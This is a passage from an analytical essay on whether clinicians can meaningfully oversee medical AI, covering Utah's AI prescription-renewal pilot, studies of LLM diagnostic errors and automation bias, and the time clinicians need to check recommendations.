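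Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, cite an evaluation in which several LLMs did well on some final diagnoses and management tasks but less well at listing possible diagnoses from incomplete information.

An average score can also hide rare, severe errors. In the 2024 trial, a wrong next step scored zero, the same as a blank, even if the step was dangerous. The model's result also came from only 18 answers, three for each case. Even a much larger test could miss a serious problem. If a system makes a life-threatening mistake once in 1,000 cases, a test on 250 cases has a 78% chance of finding none.

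The doctors may have scored low with GPT-4 partly because of how they used it. Of the 50 doctors, 14 had used an LLM once or never, whereas the researchers refined their prompt before testing the model alone. The researchers suggest that training or ready-made prompts could help doctors get better results from it. If so, the trial supports better training at least as much as it supports less clinician review.

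Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the gap between model and doctor may have grown. But better scores on the same kind of written case would not solve most of these problems.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah was the first American state to try this approach with prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. In January 2026 the office announced an agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up whose system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions.

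A patient confirms their identity and location online and names the drug. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and changes in health, looks for drug interactions, and decides whether to recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a launch price of $4.

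The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The system may not start a new treatment or change a dose.

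It must pass a case to a doctor if the request falls outside its guidelines, the case is complex or the information conflicts. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out how the state would reduce doctors' review if the system proves safe:

- **Phase 1:** A doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
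- **Phase 2:** The renewal goes out and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
- **Phase 3:** The system renews prescriptions and clinicians check a random sample.

Other accounts differ on how much review each phase involves. At launch, Becker's Hospital Review reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than reviewing all of them.

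Reviewing a prescription renewal after it goes out is easier to defend than reviewing a new treatment that way. The patient already takes the drug, so a clinician who finds a problem the next day can often phone before another dose does much harm. The delay is riskier if the drug is a blood thinner and the patient has started bleeding.

### Who answers for a mistake

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service and preserves an injured patient's right to seek a legal remedy from the company. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the system to the same standard as a doctor.

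But the company's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims over renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

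Professional discipline is a separate problem. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, reports that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to the contract. A licensed doctor approves the renewal in Phase 1, but usually none would in Phase 3, so a patient could sue the company but might have no individual professional to complain about.

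It is uncertain whether Doctronic's system is subject to federal regulation. The company regards it as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts told the Associated Press that it probably falls under the FDA's authority (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### What the first results show

Adam Oskowitz, the doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Politico that its system is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". Before launch, the company told regulators that the AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The company reviewed those cases itself, and planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable.

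In May the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the rest. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and thought the other 31% were overly cautious.

For every 100 requests, the system would therefore have renewed about six that the first doctor was not yet ready to approve. It also held back about nine that a doctor thought it could have renewed. The state's office said it welcomed this caution in a new system and was not in a hurry to reduce it.

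A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Because the second doctor apparently saw only the disputed cases, the second review could raise this figure but not lower it. A fairer check would also have given the second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

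The doctors also based their judgement on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI did not ask about a recent fall and the patient did not mention it, the doctor might well approve the renewal too, and the state would count that as agreement.

The American College of Physicians (2026) told Utah's medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety, and warned of automation bias. A better test would have doctors decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews behind these results, although the state has begun an independent review.

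Utah's plan is therefore awkward because it uses doctors' review to gather evidence for ending that review. The doctors' agreement with the AI is good evidence if they check carefully, but their checks may also be preventing harm. If they approve almost automatically, their agreement is weak evidence and the checks protect few patients.

The safety record so far also comes from a period when a doctor had to approve every renewal. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reported serious incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

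Utah has set a numerical standard for another company, Legion Health. Doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 requests before it can move to review after the fact, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000 before it moves to monthly sampling. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of both thresholds, as would 97%, if the state counts agreement the same way for both companies.

### Objections from doctors and the state's replies

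On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They wrote that each refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that without one a patient could stay on an outdated or unsuitable drug for months or years. They also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* of a patient who asks for a prescription renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. A clinician then has to judge whether the drug caused it.

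The state refused the next day. It said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that Doctronic had to report every month and that the state could cancel the pilot. Its main reason was that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the programme already met the standard of care. That answers the objection to Phase 1, but not the board's concern about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board.

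The May memorandum gives a more substantial defence by comparing the AI with ordinary care instead of ideal care. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with only a limited look at each patient. Pharmacists in most states can dispense an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and some of them may run out of medicine.

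The memorandum cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which includes being unable to afford the drug.

The comparison with ordinary care is reasonable, and it is a problem for defenders of clinician review, because a doctor who approves a queue of refills at a glance isn't providing much oversight either. But the memorandum itself says that a patient's full record matters most in chronic disease. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether their kidneys are failing or whether a hospital told them to stop taking one of them.

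The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require it for renewal. One reason it gave for not requiring records was that the list already excluded the drugs for which they matter most. Yet in the same document it proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring laboratory results for several others, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. This suggests that the original list was too broad, even though clinical experts had removed several drugs before launch.

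### Where the boundary lies

In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Doctronic had said in the summer that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Its 12-month agreement ends around January 2027 unless the state extends it. Utah has so far tested AI renewal of these prescriptions only with a doctor checking the work.

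Meanwhile, the state is widening the range of tasks. On 5 October it announced three more pilots, all of which start with clinicians reviewing the AI's work. In one, August AI will renew prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that this pilot has clearer liability terms, better access to patient records and outside evaluation. These closely match what critics had found lacking in the first pilot. In another, Nolla Health will go beyond renewals and prescribe some acne treatments for the first time.

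Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny. Doctronic's founders hope to add some injectable drugs, and Oskowitz imagines AI taking over other routine tasks such as ordering tests. But Jim Hotaling, a surgeon in Utah's initiative who leads innovation at University of Utah Health, told FOX 13 that the goal "is not to take the human out of the loop".

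Toma and Yusupov object to automating easy cases even when the system handles them well, because clinicians would be left with only the hardest cases and could lose the skills that routine work maintains. Bounded autonomy relies on these clinicians to handle escalations, but would then make them worse at it, much as automation made pilots worse at flying manually.

The boundary also depends on the system detecting when a case falls outside it. Renewing a blood pressure drug for a stable patient is routine, but the system first has to find out whether the patient is stable. If it mistakes a side effect for a passing headache, it will not escalate the case, and a clinician will see it only if it is in the sample. With a 10% sample, clinicians would not see about nine in ten of these cases.

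## Can clinicians tell when a recommendation is wrong?

Clinicians need to be able to recognise a wrong recommendation, whether they review every one or only audit a sample. This ability, called epistemic capacity, is the first of the four conditions. It depends on what the clinician knows about the patient, the medicine and the system, and on the kind of mistake, since some are much easier to spot than others.

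### How often current systems make serious errors

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; updated 2026) has some of the most detailed figures. The researchers adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take. For each case, three physicians rated how much each action would help or harm the patient. The researchers then had twenty LLMs, and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering, write plans for the cases. An automated grader compared the plans with the physicians' ratings.

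The plans contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the tools that search the literature did best. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the weakest system was better than inaction. These figures measure potential harm, not actual injury, and they come from cases that a primary care doctor had found hard enough to ask a specialist about. On such cases, a doctor using one of the best systems might see a potentially severe error in about one of every 35 plans.

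Such errors also occur in practice. Physicians who reviewed the records of an LLM tool at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024 found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*.

Current models also react to details that should not matter. Wu and colleagues had specialists choose changes to each case that did not affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared LLMs with physicians on triage decisions and also found that the models' advice shifted with superficial changes in how a patient presented.

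Most LLMs in the triage comparison also recommended more care than the patient needed. A doctor may find this hard to recognise as an error, because an unnecessary referral looks like caution.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Clinicians can catch some mistakes by comparing a recommendation with the patient's test results. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* found critical errors in 13.1% of 804 answers about hearing cases, though no answer met the graders' definition of a dangerous recommendation. In 19 answers the model confused the left and right ears, and in 33 it gave a made-up or mistaken test result. An audiologist who has the test results can catch both kinds of error, but she would have more trouble with the ten answers that missed a warning sign.

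Leaving out something the patient needs (an error of omission) seems to be a larger problem than recommending something harmful (an error of commission). Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found. In *IatroBench* (2026), another AI model graded the harm in six models' answers. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.87 and 0.27.

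*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning, suggests the same, though writing a record is closer to documentation than to giving advice. It reports that GPT-5.1 left out an average of 1.45 items per record, compared with 0.68 for physicians, but invented facts about as often as they did. A reviewer who looks mainly for invented facts, the best-known failing of LLMs, would therefore miss the more common error.

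Suppose an LLM suggests painkillers, gentle exercise and a review in six weeks for a man with back pain. Each item is reasonable, but the plan omits an urgent scan, which he needs because he has started to lose control of his bladder. The doctor can read every line and find nothing to reject. To catch the error, she has to work out what the plan should contain and compare that with what the LLM suggested. Article 14 requires that she be able to override the LLM, but that doesn't help her until she has caught the error.

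The omission figures probably overstate the danger somewhat. Wu and colleagues admit that their grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned follow-up or advice to the patient, which a practising doctor might add without thinking. On the other hand, an omission counted as severe only when all three raters rated it severe.

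Wu and colleagues also tested whether doctors can fill the gaps. They asked 101 American generalist physicians to write plans for six cases each, two with ordinary reference works, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the doctors' plans modestly, but they still scored below the plans many AI systems wrote alone. The doctors left out many good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made.

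But the doctors also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 missed. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 as they used it. This is some of the best evidence that clinicians know useful things a strong model overlooks. However, these doctors wrote their own plans, and a doctor who only approves a finished plan may well think of fewer missing items.

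The reviewer may also know less than the system. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* compared the two on cases written in Kenya. Clinicians averaged 2.86 for agreement with medical guidelines, while the LLMs averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The clinicians also scored lower on whether they left out critical information. They could still notice that a drug was out of stock or that a patient could not travel, but might struggle to correct the model's medical errors.

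### Confident answers to uncertain questions

A clinician would need less medical knowledge if the system reliably indicated when it might be wrong. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 diagnoses that a calibrated system gave with 80% confidence would be correct. A doctor could then concentrate on the low-confidence answers.

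Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI*, point out that users generally cannot see how uncertain an LLM is. A doctor who feels uneasy about a case normally slows down or asks for help. Hunton and colleagues fear that a fluent answer can remove the unease without resolving the uncertainty that caused it. A colleague might look doubtful or ask a follow-up question, but a chatbot rarely challenges the doctor's reasoning.

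Doctors are also likely to consult an LLM about problems they find difficult, where they are least able to judge its answer. However, Hunton and colleagues also cite work showing that clinicians are generally good at recognising when a problem is beyond their expertise. A doctor who recognises this can ask a specialist instead of relying on her own review.

Asking an LLM the same question again may give a rough sense of how uncertain its answer is. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave seven LLMs the hospital admission records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases. Each model produced five lists of ten possible diagnoses for each patient. GPT-4o's lists had a similarity score of only 0.152, where 1 would mean identical lists. A doctor who asked only once would have seen no sign that the next list might be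 quite different.

A doctor might take disagreement between runs as a warning about a particular patient, but consistency does not identify the better model, since most of the more accurate models in this study gave less stable lists. Yu and colleagues suggest withholding answers when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. That would help only if confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and current models' scores don't seem to.

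### What wrong advice does to doctors

Researchers first measured the effect of wrong advice with systems that read medical images. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists were much less accurate when the system suggested a wrong category. Accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from about 82% to 46% among the very experienced. Experience gave some protection, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong.

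Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians on three diagnoses. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate on their own, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A standard image-reading model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. These models produced a category or a probability, but an LLM can also write a persuasive argument for its answer.

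*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one of the few randomised trials of wrong advice from an LLM. Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

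Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations, ordinary reference works, or both. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to see the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

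Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who saw the planted errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors who saw the errors also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

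Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it. Some doctors therefore chose to consult the AI and accepted at least part of its flawed advice, even though they had trained to question it.

The trial had no group without AI, so it measured how much flawed advice lowered doctors' scores, but not the effect of having the tool. The results are compatible with these doctors scoring 65% on their own, in which case even those who received flawed advice did better with the tool than they would have without it, or 80%, in which case the flawed advice left them worse off than having no AI.

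The average also obscures the effect of each planted error because it includes three cases without any. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came entirely from the other three, where the gap would have been about 23 points. This estimate is rough because a doctor who noticed one planted error might also have rejected some sound advice.

The trial's results are hard to apply to a clinic. Half the cases had planted errors, far more than a good system would make. Doctors might do worse when errors are rare because they have less reason to be suspicious. Every doctor took the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, only that it did not fully protect them. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning cues with 72 doctors who had similar training.

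GPT-4o is also an old model now, but its age matters less here than in a test of accuracy, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors would not necessarily be better at recognising the ones that remained.

Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts. Sánchez seems right that the size is uncertain. But the same pattern appeared with image-reading systems and an LLM in different countries, so the effect is unlikely to be limited to one product or group of doctors.

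### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

One remedy is for the system to show its sources, but this helps only if the clinician correctly judges whether a source supports the recommendation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 doctors who treat skin disease.

Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each one, the doctor saw an answer from CORA, a system that finds relevant passages and gives them to an LLM (Llama-4 Scout). The doctor judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question again.

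Citations were a useful signal overall of whether CORA was right. It was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought at least one passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. But when CORA was wrong and a passage still seemed to support its answer, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 decisions (34.8%). When no passage seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 (92%).

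These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good or bad citations at random. A doctor who was already unsure of her answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, which could have influenced their ratings.

A genuine citation could still plausibly lead a doctor to approve a recommendation it doesn't support. For example, an LLM might recommend a drug for a pregnant woman with a skin disease and cite a real guideline that recommends the drug for adults with that disease. If the cited passage doesn't mention pregnancy, it doesn't support the recommendation, even though it covers the right drug and condition. A doctor who checks only that the guideline exists and names the drug would probably approve the recommendation.

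In the study, CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 of the 736 decisions. The doctors had been right on their own in 48 of these, but after seeing CORA's answer they were right in only 31 of those 48. In the other 44, the doctor had also started with a wrong answer, and none of them reached the right one. So in nearly half of the decisions where CORA was wrong, the doctor did not know the answer either, and more care alone might not have been enough.

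The doctors could not consult textbooks or colleagues, which would have helped in practice. But CORA's designers had made checking easier by highlighting the relevant sentences, which a doctor using another product might have to find in a long document.

### Whether explanations help

Another remedy is for the system to explain its reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes uncorrected, in one of three formats.

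| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often they gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63.3–80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

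The ranges in the last column reflect whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct GPT-4's errors. Their results support this when the alternative is a ranked list, but not when it is a diagnosis with almost no explanation. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning repeated its diagnosis about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more often, and GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step.

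The researchers tried to account for GPT-4's accuracy in two ways, with conflicting results. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment. But the advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right, or both wrong, in every format. On those cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. The figure for wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning also comes from only four cases.

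The poor result for ranked lists is surprising, because a list seems likely to encourage doctors to compare options, and the FDA interprets US law as calling for one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering others. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats, and the wrong answers at the top of the lists may have been more convincing than those in other formats.

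In the study of rare blood diseases, reading the model's reasoning did not undo the effect of a wrong list of suggested diagnoses. Yu and colleagues gave 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital five cases each. The doctors diagnosed each case first from the admission record, again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a third time after reading its analysis and step-by-step reasoning. Less experienced doctors improved after seeing the suggestions, but specialists did not improve significantly. Reading the reasoning did not significantly improve the results further for the group as a whole.

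The researchers called the model's output biased when its ten suggestions left out the correct diagnosis. When the list was biased, the odds that a doctor's second diagnosis would fail to improve were about 46 times as high as when it included the answer. After the doctors read the reasoning, the odds were 54 times as high with a biased list. Both estimates are extremely imprecise, with ranges from about 6 or 7 to several thousand.

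These odds partly reflect a lack of help, because a doctor who did not know the diagnosis was unlikely to reach it from a list that left it out, whether or not the list misled her. The doctors rated biased output as less useful, but only after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis, so the ratings do not show that the doctors had recognised the problem before then.

The two experiments also tested different things. Spitzer and colleagues gave separate groups different formats, while the doctors in the blood disease study read the reasoning after they had seen the list and answered a second time. By then they may have been reluctant to change their minds. Neither experiment shows that doctors are better at rejecting a wrong answer when it comes with written reasoning than when they see the answer alone.

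Other evidence is also discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a significant number of errors. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, adding explanations to the biased model's predictions recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians had lost, a gain that could be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, says that people defer more to an AI output when it is harder to check. A long rationale could increase deference if it gives the doctor more to verify.

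### Whether written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output. Spitzer and colleagues cite research which found that explanations of a model's decision can be unfaithful, and that unfaithful explanations are little help in checking the model's reasoning.

One way to test a model's explanation is to change a detail that the explanation does not mention. Suppose a model recommends admitting a patient and gives fever and low blood pressure as its reasons. If deleting an old knee operation from the note makes the model recommend sending the patient home, its explanation left out something that affected the decision. This could well happen, because all the models that Wu and colleagues tested were sensitive to irrelevant details, but their study did not compare the models' explanations with what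 had changed their outputs.

The radiology experiment also shows that an answer and its explanation can differ in quality. GPT-4 sometimes reached the right diagnosis with a wrong explanation, and in the two formats without step-by-step reasoning it sometimes did the reverse. Radiologists accepted correct diagnoses at least as often when the step-by-step reasoning was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). They may have checked the diagnosis against the scan without checking each step of the reasoning.

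An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a model recommends a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are failing, a doctor can check the blood results and the dosing table. If they support the lower dose, the argument is sound however the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more when she tries to predict what the model will do next. She may infer from a good explanation that the model takes kidney function into account, and then trust it with a patient for whom it doesn't. She also can't use the explanation to find an influence it doesn't mention.

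### Why most overrides may be needless

A clinician who can recognise some errors will also reject some good advice. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The clinician rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. She overrides 30 wrong recommendations and 95 right ones, so only 24% of her overrides are justified.

Now suppose the developer improves the system so that only 10 recommendations are wrong, and the clinician is as good at judging them as before. She rejects 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations and 99 of the 990 right ones. Only 6 of her 105 overrides, or about 6%, are now justified.

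As before, *e* is the system's error rate and *c* is the share of errors the clinician catches. If *r* is the share of right recommendations she rejects, the share of her overrides that are justified is *ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*r*). As *e* falls, this share falls too unless she becomes more selective. To keep it at 24% with the better system, she could reject no more than about 19 of the 990 right recommendations, or 2% instead of 10%.

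With the better system, the number of wrong recommendations that get past her falls from 20 to 4, so patients would still be safer in that respect. But her review now prevents 6 errors instead of 30, while she makes about as many needless overrides. The remaining errors may also be subtler, and if she recognised only 3 of the 10, about 3% of her overrides would be justified.

A hospital could misread these figures. Suppose the clinician comes to trust the better system and rejects only 2% of its sound recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. About 17% of her overrides would then be justified, up from 6%, which looks like an improvement in her judgement, but she would catch 4 of the 10 errors instead of 6. The hospital would need to know how many errors she missed, but a log of overrides records neither those errors nor the system's omissions, which give her nothing to reject.

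The numbers in this example are invented, but Chanda and colleagues found a similar imbalance. When the doctor and CORA had given different answers and one of them was right, the doctors correctly rejected wrong advice 31 times and failed to adopt correct advice 61 times. By this measure, about a third of their rejections were justified. CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, while doctors with its help were right in 82.6%.

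Each of those 61 rejections left the doctor with a wrong answer, because a multiple-choice question has only one right answer. Treatment decisions often have more than one. If a doctor rejects a suitable antibiotic and prescribes another that works equally well, the override is needless but does no harm. If she orders an extra blood test before accepting the recommendation, the patient's treatment may be delayed by a day. If she rejects a blood thinner for a patient who needs it and prescribes nothing, he could have a stroke.

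Whether the clinician's review improves care can therefore depend on what she does instead of following the recommendation. Suppose every justified override leads to the right treatment and all mistakes are equally serious. With the first system, she then does more good than harm if fewer than about 32% (30 out of 95) of her needless overrides lead to a worse decision. With the better system, the limit is about 6% (6 out of 99). A clinician who checks a test result or calls a colleague when in doubt could stay below that limit, but one who usually substitutes her own first impression might not.

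## Do clinicians have the time and attention to check?

A doctor may know enough to recognise a wrong recommendation and still miss it because she has half a minute to look, or because the previous 200 were fine. The second condition for meaningful oversight is cognitive space, which means the time and attention she has for checking.

### How long a full check takes

To check a recommendation thoroughly, a doctor reads it, compares it with the patient's record, and opens the guideline or study that the system cites. She then considers other explanations for the symptoms, or other treatments that would suit the patient, before deciding. A busy doctor can easily stop after reading the advice, and she is then especially likely to miss anything the system left out.

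Researchers have timed parts of this process, though mostly in tasks other than reviewing treatment advice. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb a simulated primary care record, with a range of 1 minute 25 seconds to 20 minutes. The table uses this median and modest assumed times for the other steps.

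| Step | Time per recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Read the advice | 30 seconds | Assumed |
| Return to the record | 7 minutes 8 seconds | Median in the simulation |
| Check the cited source | 1 minute | Assumed |
| Consider alternatives | 1 minute | Assumed |
| Decide and note the reason | 30 seconds | Assumed |
| Total | 10 minutes 8 seconds | |

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and gets one recommendation for each would spend about 3 hours 23 minutes checking them. If her appointments last 15 minutes, that is two-thirds of the five hours she spends with patients.

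This total is probably too high for a doctor who knows her patients. At the quickest reading time in the simulation, she would spend about an hour and a half a day checking. She would have to look at the record even without AI, so the extra work may be only the other steps, which take an hour a day. That is still enough time for four appointments, and a hospital that bought the system to save time may not have set that hour aside.

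Good software can help clinicians check the record faster. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested an LLM tool, built at Duke University's health system, that searches a patient's record and links each claim to its source passage. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each worked through ten cases, five with the tool and five with the record alone. They took about 6.0 minutes per case with the tool and 9.7 minutes without it, even though the researchers had asked them to verify the tool's output. Senior physicians who did not know which method the staff had used rated the quality of the work as no worse with the tool.

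This is good evidence that checking doesn't always take more time than the AI saves. But the staff were finding and summarising information already in the record. Following a link is usually enough to check whether a fact is there, but not to decide whether the patient should have a different treatment.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) applies a similar idea to clinical guidelines. The researchers asked 14 LLMs to support their claims with word-for-word quotations. Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the guideline, so the doctor only has to judge whether it supports the claim.

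### Drafts that take as long to check as to write

Much of the evidence from everyday clinical practice concerns systems that draft replies to patients' online messages. These replies can contain substantive advice, such as whether a symptom can wait. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half each day processing about 150 inbox messages, an average of 36 seconds per message.

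AI drafts save little of this time. Researchers at New York University found that the drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds, or 7%, but TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that reviewing and editing them might cancel out the gain. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, hospital clinicians who used the drafts wrote replies faster but spent longer reading before they acted, so their total inbox time was similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found the measured savings inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

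Fixing a poor draft can take more work than writing a reply from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. In one, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require changes to her diet, but the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. That question takes seconds to type, but the doctor had to think about the patient instead of polishing the draft. The researchers have not yet measured how long doctors spend editing.

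In simulations cited by *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write notes from consultations, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note.

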